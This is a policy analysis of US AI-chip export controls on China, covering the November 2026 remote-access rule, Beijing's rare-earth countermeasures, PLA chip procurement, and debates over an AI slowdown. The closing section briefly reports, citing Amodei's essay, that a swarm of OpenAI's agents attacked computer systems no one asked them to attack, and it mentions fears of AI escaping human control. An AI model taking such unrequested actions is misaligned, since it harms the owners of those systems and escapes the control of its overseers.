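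These estimates come from a single firm and depend partly on private data. Some of the memory may also have gone into other companies' chips. But even if Samsung shipped only half as much that month, the delay still gave China much of a year's supply for Huawei.

BIS took longest to cover remote access. It advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For four years after the first chip controls, Chinese labs could therefore legally rent chips abroad that Nvidia could not sell them, and by early 2026 Chinese firms were renting about a million H100e. This delay may matter less in the long run than the delay on HBM, because Washington can still cut off access to rented chips but can't take back memory already sold.

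### The November 2026 rule

The new rule has three main parts. The first requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also applies this requirement to a centre that takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

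Morrison Foerster notes that the limit covers the combined total at "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work and data over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one large cluster across several connected buildings. A Chinese firm might still be able to rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected data centres. Those chips would be of little use for training a frontier model, which requires chips to be close together, but they could work for inference.

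Companies also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt if suppliers file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Local and other foreign operators will therefore bear most of the burden. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

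The third part responds to shell companies like the one that deceived TSMC. Foundries and packaging companies already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer or its owner is based in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence.

The rule has several gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts, although the same chips may be able to train language models. BIS will judge applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case instead of presuming denial, so a future administration could let rentals continue on a large scale. The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, which seems to leave out data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build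 one there and use it from China. The Remote Access Security Act might cover that case, because it concerns the use of chips rather than their shipment.

If BIS enforces the rule strictly, the rule could do much of what Rhodium Group's strict scenario requires. In that scenario, the compute gap reaches 12 to 1 in 2027.

### Notice, consent and mistakes

Officials had reasons to move slowly. Companies can lose a great deal when controls arrive without warning, as Nvidia did when Washington restricted the H20. Allies are also more likely to enforce a control they agreed to than one they accepted under threat, and Washington depends on Dutch and Japanese officials to inspect shipments that never pass through the United States.

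Hasty rules also contain mistakes. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies were unsure whether an older requirement still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. BIS did not confirm that it did until May 31, 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Lawyers at Morrison Foerster already dispute some of the November rule's claims about whether earlier data-centre deals were legal.

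The defence is weaker for the 2022 chip threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued that rule quickly and got the threshold wrong, which supports the argument for care, but most of the damage came from taking a year to correct it. Slow action can also leave known problems unfixed. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave chip designers about eight more months, until December 31, to apply for approved status under the foundry rules.

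Advance notice of a control does the most harm when buyers can stockpile the product. Four weeks' warning about HBM let Chinese companies buy enough for hundreds of thousands of chips, whereas the same warning about cloud rentals would have given them only four more weeks of computing. BIS could therefore restrict memory, dies and machines without warning and give data-centre operators more time. It can also take comments after a rule takes effect, as it did with its November rule, which took effect three days after filing and allowed 60 days for comments. That rule also includes a conditional 30-day exception for shipments already on their way, which reduces the disruption to companies.

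Getting allies' consent is harder to reconcile with acting quickly. If Chinese factories buy extra foreign machines at the rate Bonnet and colleagues found, they could add about $4.5 billion worth during the MATCH Act's 150-day delay, and they have known about the bill since April. Congress could reduce this stockpiling by restricting foreign toolmakers immediately and exempting each ally once it adopted its own controls, but European governments would probably object to that even more than to the present bill.

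## China's countermeasures

China's retaliation against American export controls also harms the United States. Since 2023 Beijing has restricted exports of materials that American industry needs, opened cases against American chip companies, and kept its own companies from buying chips that Washington had cleared for sale. It has often acted within days of an American move.

### Controls on materials

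On July 3, 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its controls on chipmaking equipment, China's commerce ministry announced that exporters would need a licence for gallium and germanium from August 1. Gallium is used in radar and power chips, and germanium in optical fibre and night-vision lenses. China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium and more than half of its germanium. Exporters must tell the ministry who will use the metal and what for. The ministry has 45 working days to decide, and it can refuse or ask for more documents, much as BIS can with chips.

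Chinese customs data show that China exported about five tonnes of gallium products in July 2023 and none in August, before it issued the first export licences. Exports later resumed. In December 2024, one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China's commerce ministry announced that it would in principle stop allowing exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States (quoted in Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). The price of antimony, a metal used in ammunition, had already more than tripled that year, to about $39,000 a tonne in Rotterdam. But the US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by only $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%.

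Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, gave Beijing much more leverage. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets working at high temperatures in electric cars and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them.

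China's exports of rare-earth magnets fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May 2025, 74% less than a year earlier, and only 46 tonnes went to the United States. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week, and the European price of dysprosium tripled within a month. After two rounds of trade talks, China's commerce ministry issued more export licences, and magnet exports recovered to about 6,100 tonnes in August. Beijing could do a lot of damage while giving up little trade, because the United States had imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024.

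In October 2025 China added five rare earths to its export controls and extended the controls to goods made abroad. A Japanese company, for example, would have needed a Chinese licence to export a magnet if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the magnet's value. The ministry would have reviewed applications case by case when the rare earths were for chips at 14 nm or below, or for AI with potential military uses. The rules closely resembled the American chip controls, which also cover foreign products. Most of the rules that applied abroad were due to take effect on December 1, but Beijing suspended them before then.

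| Chinese measure | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (August 2023) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US (December 2024) | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Five more rare earths, some foreign-made goods, and some battery and graphite items (October 2025) | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

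### How much the rare-earth controls won

The October controls came after the United States extended its Entity List restrictions, on September 29, 2025, to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Trump responded to the controls by threatening an extra 100% tariff. On October 30 he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year and, soon afterwards, its 2024 ban on gallium and the other metals. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl.

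The rare-earth controls very probably led Washington to give up the ownership rule. BIS had issued it only a month earlier, and officials had no other obvious reason to drop it. The controls are a weaker explanation for the rest of the truce, because the tariffs were hurting both countries and China also promised to buy American soybeans.

Washington did not loosen its limits on advanced AI chips at Busan. Trump allowed H200 sales five weeks later, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Beijing then kept most of the chips out, so it seems unlikely to have used its rare earths to get them. The link between rare earths and U.S. export controls was clearer in July 2025, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the promise to license the H20 was part of a deal on rare-earth magnets. That month Washington also lifted a restriction on chip-design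 software, imposed in May while magnet shipments were low.

Fear of retaliation has probably delayed other American rules too. Trump himself suggested that Lutnick held off on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. But BIS still issued its November 2026 rule, which Rhodium Group calls the biggest technology control of Trump's second term, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. By then, Huang's resignation and the Megaspeed affair had made inaction harder to defend at home.

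China has kept much of its leverage despite the truce. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step", which leaves it something to withhold if Washington gets tougher.

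### Pressure on American companies

In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review, and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them. The regulator gave few details. Micron said the ban put about half of its sales to Chinese companies at risk. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying memory to data centres in China.

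Banning Micron did China little harm because Chinese buyers could get similar memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or, increasingly, China's CXMT. The ban also created customers for Chinese memory makers, but it did not soften American policy, and BIS tightened its chip rules five months later.

China's market regulator opened an antitrust case against Nvidia in December 2024, a week after the United States restricted memory chip exports to China. The case was over whether Nvidia had broken the conditions on its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. One condition was to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, which American rules had since made impossible for Nvidia's best chips. The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, during American-Chinese trade talks in Madrid. After the Busan meeting, the White House said China would take steps to end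 its investigations of American chip companies, a concession Beijing could make while giving up almost nothing.

The dispute over the H20 had more practical effect. On July 31, 2025, two weeks after Washington promised to license the chip again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" that could reveal a chip's location or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and the regulator published no evidence. The suspicion had some basis, however, because American lawmakers had already proposed the Chip Security Act, which would make tracking compulsory. The act might help catch smugglers, but it would also give Beijing a better reason to refuse legal chips.

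Beijing's later actions have mostly matched American ones in kind. In June 2026, after the Pentagon added Chinese firms to its list of companies that support China's military, Beijing banned dual-use exports to ten American companies. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) describes the ban as largely symbolic, though the ten included MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States. In August, Beijing answered measures by two other American agencies with controls on drone parts and an investigation into imported office printers. The commerce ministry called this response "generally restrained", according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

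### Refusing American chips

In August 2025 Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. That autumn they told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. When Washington cleared the H200 for export in January 2026, Chinese customs told its agents to block it, and officials told companies to buy it only if necessary, according to Kumar and Sahu.

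Beijing relaxed the block slightly in July. Companies could ask to buy H200s if they said how many they wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That was less than a tenth of the roughly two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by November.

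About 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong that month, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so the stockpile would equal about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. The number may be too high, because at $25,000 each the chips would be worth $15 billion, over six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for its latest quarter. However, Nvidia might not yet have counted all of them as sold. Even a much smaller stockpile would suggest that by late 2026 Beijing was doing more than the American licence conditions to keep the H200 out of China.

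McGuire interpreted China's refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. The timing of the antitrust finding shows that Beijing does use pressure on Nvidia in trade talks. But a government that only wanted better chips would probably have accepted the H200 in large numbers. Beijing could still be holding out for Blackwells, though this explanation becomes less convincing the longer Chinese labs go without enough chips.

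Security worries explain the restrictions on government work and state-funded data centres better than they explain the limits on private companies. If officials believed that Washington could shut the chips down, they would have good reason to keep them out of power grids and ministries, but less reason to let ByteDance have 10,000 and then stop it from buying more.

Industrial policy fits the details of Beijing's H200 approvals best. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that companies have to explain why they need an H200 instead of a Chinese chip, so the approvals work like an import quota. Analysts told Feng that Beijing wanted to ease the shortage of training chips while giving domestic chipmakers time to improve. A quota of 200,000 H200s would supply less than a quarter as much compute as Huawei's 2026 output, too little to take many of Huawei's customers. Beijing can also bargain by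 raising or lowering the quota, so the motives are compatible.

Protecting Chinese chipmakers in this way leaves Chinese AI labs with less compute, so part of their shortage is Beijing's choice. Estimates of how much the American controls have slowed Chinese AI since January 2026 should therefore exclude the compute lost when Beijing turned away legal chips.

### The answer to the November 2026 rule

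BIS issued its rule on remote access on November 16. The next day, the foreign ministry condemned it as economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked it to return to consultation, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

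The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's official account of the meeting mentioned neither chip controls nor the truce. It described an agreement to draw up a plan for "strategic stability", a framework the two sides had already announced in May.

On November 23, BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List. A day later, Beijing suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for another two months. A researcher at a Chinese government institute called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). By December 5, China had announced no specific countermeasure to the November rule.

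Beijing may have been holding off on retaliation because Xi and Trump are due to meet again in Miami in December and the truce expires on January 10. The commerce ministry has also warned that the chip bills before Congress would severely disrupt trade (Hu and Liu, 2026, *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings*). Retaliating now would leave Beijing with less to threaten if the bills pass. The rule may also trouble Beijing less than it troubles Chinese AI companies. Beijing wants them to move to domestic chips, and Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), thinks a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up that move.

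### What the threat adds to the cost of a control

Even an unlikely response from Beijing can add more to a rule's expected cost than the rule costs directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new rule would cost American companies $5 billion, and that there is a 20% chance Beijing responds by cutting off magnets, at a cost of $50 billion. The expected cost is $15 billion (5 + 0.2 × 50), three times the direct cost. That risk might be worth taking for a rule that cuts China's compute by a third, but it might not be for one that closes a minor loophole. A cutoff could also hurt the American military, whose missiles need the same magnets.

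Supporters of denying China chips can reply that holding back on chip controls would not remove the danger of rare earth restrictions. China introduced its April 2025 licences in response to tariffs, so it would probably have used rare earths against the United States even without chip controls. Dropping a rule under threat also shows Beijing that threats work, as the suspension of the ownership rule may have done.

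China's leverage should also weaken as buyers find other suppliers, just as American leverage over chips does. In July 2025 the Pentagon took a stake in MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years. But the company's large new magnet factory is not due to open until 2028. Those who expect AI to advance gradually can reasonably want Washington to build up supplies before tightening controls. But anyone who thinks the next two years will be decisive has to decide before the factory opens whether a larger compute gap is worth idle car plants and delayed weapons.

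## Chinese military access to AI chips

American officials first justified the controls as a way to keep advanced computing from China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA publishes many of its purchase requests, and researchers have found hundreds for American AI chips. These requests are good evidence that military units want the chips, weaker evidence that the units got them, and little evidence of whether the controls have slowed the development of any weapon.

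### How much compute military AI needs

A drone or missile that recognises its own target runs a small model on a chip that must be light and use little power. These chips usually fall well below the performance limits in BIS's AI chip rules, so the rules do little to keep them from the PLA.

Research requires somewhat more chips. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which could help detect targets.

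A large model can run on just a few chips. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. It fits on a single server with eight H20s, which have 768 gigabytes of memory in total. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes three PLA requests for at least eight H20s to run R1. Eight H20s have about as much computing power as 1.2 H100s. One such server might be enough for a small headquarters, but running agents for thousands of officers would take far more computing power.

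The PLA would need thousands of chips to train a large model of its own. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so the laboratory that wanted 16 H100s would need 20 years to repeat the training on them. The laboratory has little reason to try, because it can download V3 for free.

### What the purchase records show

Before the controls, the PLA seems to have relied almost entirely on American designs. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) searched 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. Nearly all the chips came from American companies, and there were no orders for high-end Chinese ones. The PLA also bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that used American chips. CSET doubted that Washington could keep chips from particular buyers in China, because it would struggle to track the middlemen. CSET proposed restricting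 chips by their technical features instead, and BIS did so in October 2022.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests for bids from 2023 and 2024, after the controls began. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find the requests, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. Some specified chips from Nvidia or AMD. McFaul and Bresnick extended the search into 2026 and report hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware.

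The CSET collection leaves out classified purchases, and a request doesn't show that the goods were delivered. The documents are no longer online, and CSET doesn't cite them individually because they are sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check its interpretation.

*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the business-data company WireScreen, draws on more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a chip model. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers include operational units, such as a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force that wanted A100-class servers that could run a well-known password-cracking program.

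In WireScreen's largest case, the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, ordered a cluster of 474 servers for about $55 million. The whole sum would have bought 2,200 H100s at $25,000 each, less than 0.1% of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms can use at home and abroad.

WireScreen's title overstates its evidence. The records do not show whether controlled chips reached the military, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. WireScreen also found failed tenders, supplier shortages and higher costs, which suggest that the controls hindered the PLA's access to chips without ending it.

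Records of completed purchases are better evidence, though most involve universities. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025.

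Prices in such records give some idea of how much the controls raise buyers' costs. Reuters reviewed 26 records from 2026 for AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan. That is about $65,000 per chip, 2.6 times the $25,000 assumed above for a legally bought chip.

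Renting was much cheaper. In January the university's cybersecurity school paid 441,700 yuan (about $66,000) for seven months' access to eight H200s. If the chips were available around the clock, the price was about $1.60 per chip-hour, less than the $2 DeepSeek assumed for its weaker H800s. The controls may have more than doubled the price the university paid to buy a chip while adding little or nothing to the cost of renting one.

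Even a completed purchase may have little to do with weapons. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two H200s for its management school. The PLA Air Force Medical University wanted eight for a medical language model, according to NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips*. The PLA may also have acquired some chips before the controls. In 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of military papers, patents and tenders but could not tell whether the PLA had stockpiled its Nvidia chips before the ban, The Jerusalem Post reported.

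### DeepSeek's models and the military

The PLA can also benefit from American chips without owning any, by using models that Chinese companies trained on them. In August 2025, one unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick, who found all three requests, take them as evidence that slowing China's commercial labs will also slow its military.

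In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, and that procurement records for the PLA and its affiliates mentioned the company more than 150 times. Reuters itself found about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations that year naming DeepSeek's models, according to Taiwan News. The two counts probably cover different records. Neither count shows that DeepSeek cooperated, because anyone can download its models and a contractor can build a military system with them without asking the company.

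*Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports on a January 2026 letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China. Moolenaar cited Nvidia documents showing that the company had given DeepSeek extensive technical help. If Moolenaar's accusation is right, Nvidia helped a commercial lab whose models the military later used. That is different from working for the PLA, but the effect on military capability could be the same.

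Chinese models were about five months behind American ones in 2026, and the military effect of that lag depends on the task. Armies often take years to bring new software into service, so five months may hardly matter for translating documents or summarising reports. The lag matters more in hacking, because a newly discovered flaw can be useful immediately. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as top American models in hacking.

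### Whether the PLA would rely on American chips

Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China doesn't need them to build its military. Beijing's accusation that Nvidia built backdoors into the H20 supports his argument, as does the fact that many of the requests in CSET's collection require Chinese technology.

The tenders show that some units want American chips anyway. Both can be true, because the risk depends on how the PLA uses the chip. Putting a foreign chip in a command network would be reckless if Washington might be able to disable the chip during a war. A laboratory that uses H100s to design a missile takes much less risk, since the missile will still work if the H100s stop.

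Huang conceded more about smuggling in December 2026, when he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). These statements don't contradict his claim about the PLA, because the smuggled chips could all have gone to commercial labs.

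A commission that advises Congress on China takes the opposite view from Huang. Its November 2026 annual report concludes that China's military is seeking Nvidia's chips for AI-enabled weapons and that Chinese chips still trail American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, reports that the commission found a large compute gap and attributed it mainly to the controls. But the military may not be short of chips even if there is a national shortage, because the government can supply it first, and a few thousand chips would be less than 1% of Huawei's 2026 output.

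Supporters of the controls also argue that it makes little difference whether the buyer is military or civilian. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and its 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the government requisition civilian resources. In practice, much of China's military-civil fusion strategy works through ordinary contracts. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identifies 1,560 organisations that won AI-related work from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, across 2,857 award notices. The controls may encourage such work, since companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips depend more on Huawei and the state, and military contracts are one way to win official favour.

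If this argument is right, the military aim is also very hard to achieve. By ChinaTalk's count, China had about 1.8 million H100e within its borders in early 2026. If the government requisitioned 1% of that in a crisis, the PLA would have 18,000 H100e, almost nine times what DeepSeek used to train V3. If China had half as much compute, the same 1% would still give the PLA 9,000.

### Why small purchases are hard to stop

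The amounts of compute in the purchase records are tiny beside what a frontier lab needs:

| Use or buyer | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Server able to run DeepSeek's R1 | 8 H20s | 1.2 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical's purchase | 2 H200s | 2 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology's purchase | 8 A100s | 2.5 |
| PLA laboratory's request | 16 H100s | 16 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 2,048 H800s | 2,048 |
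| Largest American training clusters in Harithas's comparison | About 100,000 GPUs | Roughly 100,000 |

Export controls can hold back a frontier lab by making chips scarce and expensive. If smuggling doubles the price of a $25,000 chip, a lab that wants 100,000 of them pays an extra $2.5 billion. A military laboratory that wants 16 pays an extra $400,000, which a weapons programme can probably afford.

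Stricter enforcement has the same problem. If the United States had stopped 99% of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, the remaining 6,600 would have been far too few for a frontier lab, but enough to give more than 400 laboratories the equivalent of 16 H100s each. The CIA saw something similar in the Soviet Union, where important military projects got the computers they needed while factories had too few.

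Rentals inside China are harder still to block. WireScreen found that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force had signed a contract worth about $2.8 million to buy GPU time from Paratera, a Chinese computing company. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 160 chips for a year of continuous use. The chips stay in a commercial data centre, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200 requires safeguards against remote use by the military, but only for chips exported under that rule. Location tracking wouldn't help much either, because the military can rent a chip that never leaves its approved location.

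### What would show a military effect

Researchers could learn more from the procurement records by comparing tenders before and after a ban. If the October 2022 rule hurt the PLA, PLA tenders for A100s should have failed more often, taken longer or ended in a weaker substitute after it, while tenders for similarly priced unrestricted hardware should have changed less. Delivery and acceptance documents would show which chips arrived.

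Judging the controls also requires knowing what happened to the projects. If a laboratory asked for H100s, accepted Huawei chips and finished on time, the controls did it little harm. A weapons simulation that ran years late for lack of chips would be much stronger evidence that the controls worked. Large military systems are likely to provide the clearest evidence, because a unit that needs thousands of chips can't rely on a few small dealers. It would be strong evidence, for example, if the National University of Defense Technology had to cancel a planned supercomputer or build it at a fraction of the intended size.

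Some of this evidence may already exist in classified form. The House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report on Chinese models has a classified annex as well as a public one on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

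## What the dispute means for racing or cooperating with China

Beliefs about the chip controls also affect what people want Washington to do if AI becomes dangerous. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, though Jensen Huang had already publicly opposed the idea. Amodei wants tighter chip controls as part of the slowdown, while some American scholars would rather use the controls to bargain for limits on both countries. China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's essay.

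### Slowing down within a lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for alarm. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His case for the controls runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers need more time to make AI safe, perhaps an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities.
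2. American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones. If they slow down more, China goes ahead and may run the same risks less carefully.
3. Chip controls lengthen the American lead.
4. A safe slowdown therefore requires chip controls.

The present lead is too short for this plan. It has averaged seven months on Epoch AI's index, and by the rough estimate given earlier, strict enforcement would add only about three months. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic hopes for by 2028, might be enough, but Washington has not yet met the conditions for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, no plausible lead is long enough, and the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

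If American labs slowed down to work on safety, they could gain more time than the length of their lead, provided Chinese labs slowed down too. Suppose American labs lead by seven months and drop to half their normal speed. If Chinese labs keep advancing at the normal American speed, they catch up after 14 months, and the Americans have gained seven months for safety work. If Chinese labs advance at only three-quarters of that speed, they catch up after 28 months, and the gain is 14 months. Chip controls could slow Chinese labs. An American slowdown might too, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to copy.

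In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticizes the idea of an AI race and objects that the word "lead" is too vague. He argues that a higher test score matters only if it changes what one country can do to the other. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that whichever country wins will control it.

The objection about the word "lead" is good, but it doesn't always count against Amodei. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed by 4.4 months in general ability but by much more in hacking. If hacking is the main danger, American labs may have more time than the general index suggests. The relevant gap is in the ability to do AI research if the main danger is AI that improves itself, and public tests measure that ability poorly.

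### Whether anyone has spent a lead on safety

A longer lead helps only if someone uses it to slow down. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, when no Chinese lab was close. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Both companies gave up some revenue, but neither had to stop developing better models.

The American lead peaked at 14 months in May 2024, and American labs did not slow down then. Amodei argues that a pause would have achieved little, because early models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. That may be right, but the years when the lead was longest still provide no evidence that labs would use a lead for safety.

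In November 2026 Anthropic went further, committing to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one and delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. The delay is the clearest case so far of a lab slowing development for safety, but it doesn't slow the American frontier if Anthropic's rivals keep going. Amodei wants the law to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

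American companies compete with each other as well as with China, so a lead over China doesn't by itself let any of them slow down. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei accepts that the companies need government help to coordinate. Without that help, they might just use a longer lead to race each other.

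### How Beijing sees the controls

Critics of the controls argue nearly the opposite. If Chinese leaders believe Washington wants to keep China behind for good, they will work harder on their own AI and distrust American safety proposals. Chip controls encourage that belief, so they speed up the race and make an agreement less likely.

Many in China say they distrust Amodei's motives. The commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, and scholars at Fudan University have also questioned the commercial interests behind the company's policies. Some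 Americans agree. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War.

Bauschard worries about a worse outcome than distrust, citing a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI if it thought American companies were close to human-level systems. A large American lead could make China think it had little time left to act.

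The evidence that controls make China race harder is mixed. The controls strengthened China's drive to make its own chips, although that drive began long before 2022. But Beijing turned away H200s that its labs wanted, which a government racing to build the best possible model would hardly have done. Beijing has put its chip industry ahead of its AI labs, which suggests that it does not yet see the next year or two as decisive.

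The record of talks is a better test of whether controls damage trust. In November 2023, about four weeks after BIS tightened the chip rules, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory two weeks later, and officials never held a second round of the Geneva talks. The new controls may have contributed, but more than six months had already passed since the first round, and Biden left office in January.

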